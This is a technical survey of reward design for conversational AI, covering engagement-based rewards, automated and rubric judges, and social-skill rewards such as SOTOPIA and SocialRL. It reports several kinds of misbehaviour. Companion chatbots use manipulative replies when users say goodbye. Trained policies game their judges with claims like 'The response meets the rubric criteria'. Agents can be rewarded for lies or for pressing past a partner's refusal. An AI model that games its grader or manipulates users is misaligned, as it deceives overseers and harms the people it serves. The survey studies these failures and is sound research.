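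De Freitas and colleagues also said goodbye 200 times to each of six apps, each time after four exchanges of small talk. Replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app, gave no manipulative replies. The audit can't show whether engagement rewards caused these replies, since a character's clinging behaviour may also come from romantic fiction or from the user who wrote its personality. Chai, which had published its experiments with engagement rewards, had the lowest rate of the five apps that gave manipulative replies.

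### What came before long conversations in delusional spirals

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined much more serious cases, using the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. The researchers found participants through a public survey, personal referrals, journalists and a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. They then used a language model to check 391,562 messages for 28 kinds of behaviour, such as flattery and claims to be conscious.

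For each message, the researchers estimated how much longer the conversation would last, adjusting for how far through the conversation the message came. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. Conversations also lasted longer after false claims about the chatbot's abilities, but the language model's labels for those claims barely agreed with human ones (a kappa of 0.08), so that result deserves little weight.

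None of this shows that the chatbot's behaviour kept people talking. People who are already absorbed in a conversation may both continue it and invite declarations of love. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, so it may often have been reciprocating. The study also had no comparison group of people who had used chatbots without harm, and the 19 people who came forward can't represent users in general.

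For reward design, though, the correlation matters even if the behaviour doesn't cause longer conversations, because a reward model trained to predict length learns to favour whatever tends to come before long conversations. Trained on logs like these, it would give high scores to declarations of love and claims of sentience, and a policy trained on those scores would produce more of them.

### The case for using engagement

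The best argument for engagement data is that people tend to abandon tools that fail them. Chai's results fit this, since the reward model that avoided unwanted replies improved retention more than the one that prolonged conversations. Its experiments with star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding outstanding ones. Reward models that predicted whether a reply would get at least two or three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9% to 10%, while one that predicted the full four stars had no clear effect.

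Return visits can also reflect mistakes that users discover late, such as a false promise of a refund. Retention can therefore be a useful check on other rewards. Meta, for example, considered it when choosing hearts as a signal. For an entertainment chatbot, Irvine and colleagues argue that being engaging is itself the goal.

This argument is weaker when people return out of habit. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use, in which people described conflicts with the rest of their lives and relapses after trying to stop. Those relapses count as return visits in the company's data. The researchers searched for such accounts, so they can't say how common the problem is, and some critics doubt that addiction is the right word.

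A company can also raise retention without improving its agent's replies. For example, Character.AI users who tried to delete their accounts in 2025 saw a warning that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared".

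## Automated judges of reply quality

A company can see that a user never came back, but it can't easily tell which reply was the cause. Someone who reads the transcript often can. Researchers working on telephone systems had experts score calls turn by turn, then trained a program to predict those scores. Language models can now read and judge transcripts, although people still have to check their judgments.

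### An expert's running score

Interaction quality is an expert's score for a conversation up to the current turn, from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 5 (satisfied). *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) turned it into a reward. Three experts scored each of the 4,885 turns in 200 calls to Let's Go, a bus information line in Pittsburgh. A classifier learned to predict the median of their scores from 16 features, such as the speech recogniser's confidence, the number of times it had rejected the caller's words, and whether the system had just repeated a question. The features include nothing about buses or the caller's goal, so the classifier can also score a call about restaurants.

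For a call of $T$ turns that ends with a predicted quality of $q$, the reward is

$$R = 5(q-1) - T$$

A call with the top score receives a bonus of 20, the same as a successful call under the older formula. Each quality level below that reduces the reward by as much as five extra turns would.

Ultes and colleagues trained policies for user satisfaction on simulated calls in six other domains and compared them with policies trained for task success. Without recognition errors, the two sets of policies had success rates within 4 percentage points of each other in five of the six domains. With errors in 15% of the input, training for satisfaction instead of task success lowered the success rate from 79% to 66% on Cambridge hotels but raised it from 58% to 65% on San Francisco restaurants. The paper's explanation for the losses is that when there are many recognition errors, a successful call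 full of misunderstandings is hardly more satisfying than a failed one, so success adds less to the reward.

Predicted quality rose in every domain, but the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result, so the rise is weak evidence of a better experience for callers. A test with paid callers to the Cambridge restaurant line is better evidence. The policy trained on interaction quality succeeded about as often as the one trained on success, repeated itself less, and received slightly higher satisfaction ratings from callers. The test covered only two policies per reward, so the difference in satisfaction could easily be due to chance.

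Ultes (2020), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, replaced the classifier with a neural network that processes the features in sequence. He found that earlier accuracy figures were too high because parts of the same call had appeared in both the training and the test data. When each call was used only for training or only for testing, average accuracy across the five levels was 0.44 for the old classifier and 0.54 for the new network. In simulation with 30% errors, policies trained on the network's scores succeeded in 82% of calls on average, compared with 83% for policies trained on success. Calls were about half a turn shorter with the policies trained on the network's scores.

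How well a learned reward works on a new task depends heavily on the choice of features. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, predicted the experts' scores from the words of the conversation instead. On a harder version of the bus task, again with simulated callers, this reward raised success from 81% to 97%. In a preliminary test on restaurants, it gave only 44% success, against 99% for the ordinary success reward, because much of what the network had learned from the text of bus calls didn't carry over.

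Outside annotators' scores can agree fairly well with users' own ratings. In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019), a study from Amazon, annotators' labels correlated at 0.76 with users' ratings of the same turns.

### Ways to turn a judgement into a number

Most reward models learn from annotators' choices between two replies to the same prompt. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking by paired comparison:

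$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the conversation, and the left side is the probability that annotators prefer reply $y^+$ to reply $y^-$. Training adjusts $r$ to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Equal scores imply a 50% chance, a lead of 1 point implies 73%, and a lead of 3 points implies 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The formula also represents quality as a single number, so no set of scores can fit the preferences of annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

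A prompted judge needs no such training, and the simplest method is to have it score each reply. With a prompt in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gives a whole number from 0 to 100 after considering helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. Judges tend to give high scores when they have nothing to compare a reply with. In *QUEST* (2026), a project that trained research agents, a judge marked each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and about half of the scores were close to the maximum, which leaves GRPO little difference between scores to learn from.

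Comparing replies with each other avoids this, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the size of the group. Judging every pair in a group of eight replies takes 28 comparisons. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a scheme of three knock-out tournaments, which takes 21. Comparing each reply with one fixed reply, called an anchor, takes only eight, as many judgements as scoring the replies one at a time.

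The anchor that a judge compares replies with has to be about as good as the policy's own replies. *QUEST* tried having the judge answer "win", "tie" or "lose" against a report from a stronger model, but the judge answered "lose" nearly every time, which was as useless as the inflated scores.

Comparing replies introduces position bias, a tendency to favour a reply because of where it appears in the prompt. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) judges each pair twice with the order swapped, which doubles the number of calls to the judge, and records a tie if the verdicts disagree.

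Rubrics break the judgement into separate questions. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $g_j$ is 1 when the judge finds that it applies and 0 otherwise, a common form of the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Rubrics can use negative weights to penalize faults. HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics, includes one in which a user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone. A reply earns 9 points for direct instructions on relieving the strain and 6 for advice to text less and call more, but loses 5 if it doesn't say when to seek professional help. On these three criteria alone, a reply that gives only good exercises earns 4 of the 15 available points, for a score of (9 − 5)/15, or about 0.27.

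A rubric lets the designer see what the policy is rewarded for, which a single score from a reward model does not. But it covers only the criteria its writer thought of, and it may be hard to list what makes a counsellor's reply good.

### Beam's helpfulness reward

Reflection AI used nearly all of these methods to make Beam better at open-ended conversation, and documented which of them failed. The process begins with people. Five annotators compare a reply from Beam with an anchor, say which they prefer, and rate the replies from 1 to 5 on nine attributes:

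- safety, correctness and compliance with explicit constraints
- intent understanding, or grasping what the user is really asking for
- coverage, or addressing every relevant part of the request in enough depth
- proactivity, or anticipating needs without overstepping
- focus, or the absence of tangents, filler and repetition
- clarity and tone

The label is the mean of the ratings from the three annotators who agree most. This removes careless answers but can also remove sincere minority views. The company collected new labels every two weeks on replies from the latest versions of Beam to 200–300 prompts.

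These labels calibrate two automated judges. One supplies the reward during training, and the other compares finished models on 455 prompts. Because the judges are separate, a model that exploits a flaw in the training judge doesn't automatically score higher on the test. The separation is only partial, since both judges are calibrated on labels from the same annotators and may share flaws.

In training, the judge compares Beam's answer to each prompt with a fixed anchor reply on the nine attributes. It returns one of five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, which are converted to a reward between 0 and 1. Reflection AI found some anchors too easy to beat, the opposite of the problem in *QUEST*. The policy scored near the top from the start against weak anchors, and reached the top by the end of training against replies from mid-sized models. The company also checked the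 anchors for factual errors and outdated information, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate passed.

This set-up doesn't need a second judge call to correct for position bias, because the company fixed whether Beam's reply or the anchor came first for each prompt. Suppose the judge adds 0.25 to whichever reply comes first. If Beam's replies come first for a prompt, they all gain 0.25, the group's mean rises by the same amount, and every advantage stays the same. If the order had varied within the group, some replies would have gained 0.25 by luck. The cancellation can't be perfect with only five score levels, because a reply already at the top level can't score any higher.

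The company tried two alternatives to the five-level verdict, and both did worse. In the first, the judge scored each reply on its own, and the scores within each group covered only about a quarter of the reward range. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would spread them out again, but it would also magnify the judge's random errors. The second used preference logits, the raw numbers from which the judge model computes the probability of each verdict. These soon gave almost the maximum reward to replies that were barely or no better than the anchor. A likely explanation is that logits reflect how sure the judge is that one reply is better, and it can be almost certain even when the difference is very slight.

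Comparing replies with an anchor doesn't always work better than scoring them individually. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) used judges to pick a better and a worse reply from a set. A stronger reference ranking supported 84.4% of the choices based on anchor comparisons and 85.1% of those based on single scores. A compressed scale may have done less harm there because the project needed only the two extremes of each set, whereas GRPO uses every score in the group.

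Beam's training judge also liked long answers. Reflection AI subtracted a penalty that grew in proportion to the length of the final answer.

The first version of the recipe peaked early and then collapsed, as the policy learned to exploit the judge. The company switched to stronger judges and better anchors for the second version, which levelled off early. After the company fixed further hacks, the third version kept improving throughout training. The company also added graders that penalise faults such as needless follow-up questions.

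The final model scored about 1044 on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, with the open-weight model GLM 5.2 set at 1000. A 44-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons. The test judge predicted a win rate of 56.5% against GLM 5.2, and the win rate among human raters was 56.3%.

That is an unusually close match, and good evidence that a recently calibrated judge can predict people's overall preference between two models. The judge may still have been wrong about individual replies, since errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. The reward also accounts for only part of the improvement, because training the model to imitate better examples had already raised its starting point by about 100 Elo points, from a win rate of roughly 24% to 37%.

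### From coverage to focus

The fortnightly labels also showed that coverage had the largest influence on which reply annotators preferred with early versions of Beam, but that it mattered less, and focus mattered more, as Beam got stronger.

The weights depend on how the available replies differ as well as on what people value, so they can shift this way even if people's tastes stay the same. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. A weak model's reply may omit the warning that hot water shrinks wool, so annotators prefer a reply that includes it. Once every reply includes the warning, they choose on concision instead, preferring the reply that leaves out the history of detergents.

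A judge calibrated only on the early labels would keep rewarding coverage, so the policy would keep adding material even after people had begun to find such replies bloated. However, Reflection AI found that all nine ratings largely reflected one common quality factor, which had a correlation of 0.95 with overall preference. The Bradley-Terry assumption of a single scale was therefore reasonable within a batch of labels, even though the qualities that made up that scale changed between batches.

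### Replies that claim to be good

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

A judge's score combines the reply's true quality, the judge's bias $B$ and random noise $\epsilon$. Over many replies the noise mostly averages out, but the bias doesn't because it pushes every update in the same direction. The policy can then raise its score by increasing $B$ without improving the reply.

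In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on science questions with a rubric reward. Before reinforcement learning, one model imitated complete answers from a larger model that could see the rubric and was told to maximise the score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its replies for claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric.

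One prompt asked for the derivation of a formula in statistical physics. The model's reply included claims that it presented the derivation, that it was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The excerpt in the paper contains no derivation, yet the judge gave the reply full marks. Another model's reply, which contained equations, scored 0.648.

Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged replies. They instructed it not to give credit for such claims and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, and a program that checked the quotations lowered the average by only another 0.02. The judge could evidently spot the trick once its prompt described it.

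The other repair changes the training before reinforcement learning. A second model wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities at each token, while the larger model could see the rubric. After the same 600 steps, the keyword search flagged only 1.7% of the second model's replies, and regrading barely changed its score (0.894 to 0.889). Wang and colleagues suggest that the model trained to copy complete answers picked up a few boastful phrases from them, which the reward then made more frequent.

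Removing the instruction to maximise the score didn't fix the imitating model's behaviour. In another run without that instruction, the model began to write plans instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it received full credit for telling the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, though it did neither itself.

It is easy to require quotations from any rubric judge, and an obvious use would be checking a customer-service agent's claim to have "fully addressed your concerns". Wang and colleagues used the requirement to regrade finished replies, not as a training reward, and a policy trained against it might learn to write sentences that make good quotations.

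### Penalties that change during training

Regrading works once someone knows how a model is exploiting the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) look for new exploits during training. They tested this mainly on a model that writes a counsellor's next reply to a patient. The reward came from a Bradley-Terry model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences.

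Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, with their scores and a note of which ones scored above their group's average. It looks for bad habits among the high scorers and may add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every reply against the list, and each habit it finds lowers the reward by 0.5:

$$R_t = s - 0.5\,n_t$$

Here $s$ is the reward model's score, and $n_t$ is the number of habits in the reply that are on the list at step $t$. By the Bradley-Terry formula, psychologists would prefer a reply that scores 0.5 higher about 62% of the time, and one penalty of 0.5 cancels that lead. A habit leaves the list when none of the sampled replies shows it.

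Baldo and colleagues also trained a model to write short stories, using a reward model based on readers' preferences. The table gives scores on outside tests, from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. The end score is an average over the last part of training.

| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
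| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

When the reward model was used alone, its score kept rising while the outside scores fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%, and nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic". A judge that sees a single reply has no basis for penalising "Okay", because the opening is a fault only when it recurs across many replies. The method therefore has a model read replies in batches. Other habits on the list do harm individual replies, such as asking a patient several questions at once or explaining brain mechanisms unprompted.

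Training on longer conversations, in which the reward model could see earlier replies, didn't stop the decline. Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model by retraining it with about 15,000 added pairs, each containing a clean reply and one with a known bad habit. Its accuracy on the test set hardly changed (78.5% before and 78.6% after), and the policy hacked it again, mostly with new habits.

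The outside tests used language models as judges, and the counselling test also used simulated patients, so they don't show that real patients would be better off. Two other judges rated the same counselling model higher. Still, the largest gain was in natural, unformulaic language, which the penalties mainly target. The penalties also reflect the biases of the model that writes them. One applies to a counsellor who prefaces an observation with "tell me if this misses the mark", which some psychologists might call good practice.

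### Why people still have to read the replies

An automated judge can replace people when there are too many replies for them to judge. Each of Baldo and colleagues' main training runs produced more than 100,000 replies, while Reflection AI's annotators worked through a few hundred prompts every two weeks.

On questions with known answers, a judge can also stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge's estimated probabilities with the answer key over 25,600 replies per run, and the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. The same check isn't possible for tone or focus, which have no answer key.

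A stronger judge can help detect reward hacking, but only partly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the policy's replies every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger model from another family, and treated a large gap between their grades as a sign of hacking. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge isn't ground truth either. If both models favour long or confident answers, the gap stays small while the replies get worse. Collecting more verdicts doesn't correct this shared bias. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows mathematically that treating a biased judge's choices as human ones can move the learned reward away from what people want.

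Finding that error requires people to read the policy's current replies. Data labeled before training contains hardly any replies that open with "Okay", so a reward model can do well on it and still be easy to exploit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a similar finding that fixed rubrics become outdated as the policy changes.

Fresh labels are limited by what the annotators are able to judge. In the refund example, an annotator who reads only the chat may well prefer reply B, which makes a false promise, and a judge that agreed perfectly with that annotator would also score reply B higher.

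## Scoring social appropriateness

Reply B in the refund example is warm and attentive but dishonest. Whether it is socially appropriate depends on how the designer defines the term, which covers at least five things, and a reply can satisfy some of them while failing others.

| Meaning | A failure in the refund chat | What a scorer needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding abuse | The agent insults the customer | The reply alone |
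| Suitable tone | The agent jokes with a furious customer | The reply and the conversation so far |
| Respect for boundaries | The agent keeps asking why the item came back after the customer declined to say | Everything the customer has refused |
| Keeping the relationship intact | The agent proves its point so thoroughly that the customer stops replying | The turns that follow |
| Not flattering | The agent agrees that the customer read the rules correctly, which isn't true | The conversation and the facts |

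Insults are the easiest to score because they are visible in the reply itself. Flattery is much harder to score because it tends to improve the tone and the relationship, and the recipient may mistake it for objectivity, as in the advice experiments.

Scoring social appropriateness requires a standard. Designers can write rules, collect annotators' opinions, or use the developer's published policy, such as OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Outsiders can at least read and dispute a published policy. Annotators' norms are harder to inspect once a reward model has learned them. When a language model writes the criteria, the norms come from its training data, and perhaps nobody chose them deliberately.

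No source of norms is neutral. An agent that uses first names and jokes about a late parcel will seem friendly to some customers and disrespectful to others. A single reward for all customers has to favor either the manner one group prefers or something in between.

### From written rules to a reward

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that was an early attempt to turn written rules into a reward. The researchers split good conduct into separate rules, such as not insulting the user, and asked people whether a given reply broke a given rule. They then trained a model on these judgements and used its scores as part of the reward. People are more consistent when judging whether a reply breaks one rule than when judging whether it is good.

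OpenAI's method two years later needed fewer human judgements. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) starts from the instructions that a company would otherwise write for its annotators. Under a simplified instruction for requests that the model should refuse outright, a response scores 7 if it briefly apologises and says the model can't help. Each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, lowers the score by 1 point, and a refusal that contains forbidden content gets the lowest score, 1.

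"I'm sorry, I can't help with that" scores 7. The same reply scores 6 if it adds that the user should be ashamed of asking, and 1 if it then gives the forbidden information. A reward model trained only on helpfulness might well rank these three replies in the opposite order. The researchers therefore use the rule-based rankings to fit a second reward function, which takes only yes-or-no facts about the reply as input, and combine it with the helpfulness score.

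Later systems kept the small yes-or-no checks but changed who writes them. Rubrics such as HealthBench's have criteria specific to each conversation, and some recent methods have a language model write new criteria for every reply. Researchers have also moved from scoring single replies to scoring whole conversations. A rule about refusals can catch a rebuke in a single reply, but judging a compliment may require the earlier turns, since the same compliment may be kind at the start of a conversation and evasive ten turns later.

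### Private goals and a partner who can't see them

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou and Zhu, 2023) is an environment for studying conduct over many turns. Two agents play characters in an everyday scene, and each has a private goal. In a typical scene, Ethan wants to get Benjamin to play faster in a board game without offending him.

When the conversation ends, a judge scores each character on seven dimensions. Goal completion, believability and knowledge gained run from 0 to 10, and the effect on the relationship runs from −5 to 5. Keeping secrets and following social rules run from −10 to 0, so an agent can only lose points on them. The seventh dimension is financial and material benefit. The overall score is the unweighted average, so an agent that breaks a social rule to raise its goal score from 5 to 10, and loses 5 points for it, ends with the same overall score.

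*SOTOPIA-π* (2024) used GPT-4's scores from this environment as a training signal. To reward single remarks, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, had GPT-4o read each finished conversation $\tau$ and rate how much every utterance $a_t$ contributed to the result, from 0 to 1. The utterance's reward is

$$r_t = G \cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t, \tau)$$

where $G$ is the score of the whole conversation and $\mathcal{A}$ is the rating. If the conversation scored 9 for its goal, a remark rated 1 earns 9 and a remark rated 0.3 earns 2.7. In a conversation that scored 2, the same ratings earn 2 and 0.6.

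The researchers scored the goal, the relationship and knowledge, put the three scores on a common scale and averaged them. They then trained a reward model to predict the average from the conversation so far, because the later turns don't exist yet during training.

Reinforcement learning improved the goal score only when the labels were made with hindsight. The starting model, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate GPT-4o's conversations, scored 6.76 for goals on a set of hard scenarios. Reinforcement learning raised that to 7.81 when the labelling model saw complete conversations. When the labelling model saw only the preceding turns, the trained model scored 6.69, slightly below the starting model.

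On the full set of scenarios, with the starting model as partner and GPT-4o as judge, the results were as follows.

| Reward | Goal | Relationship | Secrets | Social rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.80 | 3.08 | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| Goal only | 8.11 | 3.11 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Relationship only | 8.33 | 3.95 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 8.57 | 3.81 | −0.61 | −0.08 |

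Training on the relationship score alone raised goal scores more than training on the goal score did. This may be because good relationships help people get what they want. But the same judge scores both the relationship and the goal, and it may also give higher goal scores to conversations that end pleasantly.

The combined reward made the agent worse at keeping secrets, which the reward did not include. With three other sets of weights, the secrecy score fell further, to between −0.74 and −1.31. The cause is unclear, because rewarding the goal, the relationship or knowledge alone barely changed the secrecy score.

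Human raters also scored goal completion on the hard scenarios. Moving from the *SOTOPIA-π* method to the goal-only reward raised GPT-4o's score by 0.37 and the human score by 0.39. Adding the relationship and knowledge rewards raised GPT-4o's score by another 0.60, from 7.21 to 7.81, but the human score by only 0.09, from 5.80 to 5.89. Yu and colleagues cite the human scores as evidence against reward hacking, and four other language models also rated the combined reward as better. But the added rewards barely raised the human score, so the language models may all be giving credit for something the raters didn't value.

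### SocialRL and its changing weights

*SOTOPIA-RL* still trains on one utterance at a time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, train on complete conversations and score each reply on six dimensions. A judge writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each dimension, fitted to that moment in the conversation, and checks the reply against them. The score on dimension $i$ at turn $t$ is the share of its $M_i$ criteria that the reply passes:

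$$r_{t,i} = \frac{1}{M_i}\sum_{j=1}^{M_i} \text{pass}_{i,j}, \qquad R_{\text{process},t} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_{t,i}\, r_{t,i}$$

The weights $w_{t,i}$ add up to 1 and change as the conversation moves on. The judge decides from the context whether it is in an early, middle or late stage, then adjusts a standard set of weights, with no weight above 0.5. Early turns favour rapport and coherence, middle turns favour the goal, and late turns favour a good ending. For comparison, the researchers also tried a simpler schedule with weights set by hand:

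| Dimension | What it asks of the reply | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal advancement | Does it bring the agent's own goal closer? | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Strategic positioning | Is this a sensible tactic now? | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Relational attunement | Does it respect the partner's feelings and dignity? | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Persona consistency | Does it fit the character? | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
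| Contextual coherence | Does it follow from what came before? | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Turn quality | Is it concise and natural, without stalling? | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under the hand-set schedule, a reply that fails only on relational attunement scores 0.70 early in the conversation and 0.90 near the end, so the penalty for tactlessness is three times as large at the start.

In the main method, the judge reads each reply before setting the criteria and weights used to score it. Two replies to the same message can therefore be scored differently, which makes their scores harder to compare.

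The last reply, at turn $T$, also receives a score for the outcome:

$$\tilde{R}_t = \begin{cases} 0.3\,R_{\text{process},t} & \text{if } t < T \\ 0.3\,R_{\text{process},t} + R_{\text{outcome}} & \text{if } t = T \end{cases}$$

The outcome reward has a weight of 1 and the process reward a weight of 0.3, but the agent collects the process reward at every turn. Suppose each reply passes 80% of its criteria, earning 0.24, and the outcome scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. A conversation that succeeds after five replies earns 5 × 0.24 + 1 = 2.2, while one that fails after ten replies earns 2.4. SocialRL also discounts rewards by 5% per turn, which lowers the totals to about 1.90 and 1.93. The reward therefore gives the agent little reason to finish early, apart from the criteria that penalise stalling.

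Wang and colleagues trained four small models and tested them on three sets of scenarios derived from SOTOPIA and one from film and television scripts. Goal achievement rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points, with 0-to-10 scores converted to percentages. Averaged over the four tests, the gain was 17.6 points for Gemma-3-4B, 11.1 for Qwen2.5-7B, 4.5 for Qwen3-8B and 3.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The judge's average relationship score also rose in 15 of 16 cases (four models on four tests) and fell slightly in the other, from 1.83 to 1.81 on a scale from −5 to 5. GPT-5.5, the largest model used as a conversation partner, was less easily persuaded on the hard scenarios. With it as the partner, Qwen3-8B's goal score fell from 6.58 to 5.94 and Gemma-3-4B's fell from 7.05 to 6.22.

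The researchers removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered. These results are for Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5.5 as its partner, and the relationship scale runs from −1 to 1.

| Version | Goals achieved | Relationship change |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 52.5% | 0.458 |
| Full SocialRL | 63.3% | 0.516 |
| Outcome reward only | 53.2% | 0.460 |
| Without goal advancement | 55.3% | 0.486 |
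| Without strategic positioning | 56.1% | 0.479 |
| Without relational attunement | 61.8% | 0.401 |
| Equal weights at every turn | 58.7% | 0.472 |
| Hand-set weights for each stage | 60.4% | 0.487 |
| Best constant weights | 60.9% | 0.468 |
| GRPO in place of PPO | 53.4% | 0.436 |

When trained without a score for relational attunement, the agent achieved almost as many goals but left its partner less well disposed toward it than the untrained model did. This is the study's clearest sign that an agent can achieve its goals in ways that harm the relationship, and that a separate score can limit this harm.

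The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the reward. With the same reward, GRPO barely raised the untrained model's goal score and lowered its relationship score. This version of GRPO uses one expected reward for all replies at the same turn number, even though the speakers may have agreed by then in one conversation and be quarrelling in another. PPO estimates the expected reward separately for each situation.

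The stage weights brought a smaller gain of 2.4 points over the best constant weights. The researchers repeated each evaluation five times, which measures variation between conversations but not between training runs, so a gain this small may not be reliable.

### Pleasant talk without a purpose, and the reverse

A conversation can get a high relationship score without achieving anything. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, trained an agent to write a private strategy before each reply. The reply then earns a reward either for progress towards the goal or for following the strategy. The goal reward applies only if the goal scores of several sampled replies have a variance above 0.3, because smaller differences may be noise in the judge. Adding a space or changing one word in a dialogue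 produced variances of up to 0.6, so noise can still exceed the threshold.

When the researchers removed the goal reward, the average goal score fell from 7.63 to 7.21, while the relationship score barely changed, from 3.40 to 3.39. They illustrate the change with a conversation between Finnegan, a painter, and Isabella, who treats injured animals. With the goal reward, Finnegan keeps asking about her cases. Without it, he fills his replies with similes about coastal breezes and steady lanterns, and according to the researchers, the two exchange compliments for nine turns without making progress.

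The full transcripts show a weaker contrast. In both versions, Isabella praises the paintings and Finnegan asks about her work. Near the end she asks whether her compliments bother him, and he answers only in the version without the goal reward. The averages are therefore better evidence than the anecdote. They suggest that a relationship score can stay the same when the agent gets less done, so it can't replace a check on task completion.

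An agent can complete its task and still be unpleasant to work with. *CollabBench* (2026) trained agents to play cooperative games with simulated partners of different personalities. The reward combined the game result with a judge's scores for helpfulness, trustworthiness and empathy, and a bonus for sending messages. When the reward included only the game result, the agents gradually stopped communicating and played as if they were alone.

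Fifteen people then played a household-chores game with three versions of the agent. Both trained versions finished in fewer steps than the untrained one. Participants described the version without the social rewards as efficient but cold, and rated it well below the full version for trust and empathy. The group was small and mostly young men, but they were real people, not simulated partners. Even the full version sometimes sent formulaic messages with little content, and the researchers consider reward hacking of such scores an open problem.

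### Getting one's way

Most of the other results in this section come from conversations between models that another model grades, and the size of the gain can depend on the partner. On the hard scenarios, *SOTOPIA-RL* raised the goal score from 6.76 to 7.75 with the starting model as partner, but only from 6.54 to 6.71 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

SocialRL's judge agreed closely with people. Three annotators scored 100 conversations, and their average ratings correlated at 0.93 with the judge's goal scores and 0.95 with its relationship scores. This is good evidence that the judge scores transcripts much as a person would, but it doesn't show that the partner would still think well of the agent after learning what it was really trying to do.

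This matters because the skill is getting another person to do something. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can win a negotiation. Their formula scores an utterance by how much it contributes to the result, so a lie that secures the deal can receive nearly the full score.

SocialRL's goal judge can similarly reward an agent for pushing past a partner's boundaries. It gives a score of 1 only if the partner clearly agrees or the intended result is beyond doubt, and it counts a soft refusal as a failure. In an example from the paper, a teammate answers a request for help with "I wish I could, but I just can't." An agent that politely accepts this answer gets 0 for the goal, but it would get 1 if it pressed until the teammate gave in.

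A relationship score can catch some of this, since it should fall if the teammate gives in but resents the pressure. But SocialRL's relationship judge rates only how the partner's view of the agent has changed, not whether the agent earned that view honestly. Suppose an agent selling a used bicycle falsely claims that another buyer is on the way. The customer pays the full price and leaves happy, so the agent gets full marks for the goal and a good relationship score. An honest seller who had to offer a discount might get the same relationship score and 0 for the goal.

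The lie therefore still has the higher total when the two scores are added. Adding them could even favour better-hidden manipulation, because the relationship score falls only when the partner notices something and dislikes it.

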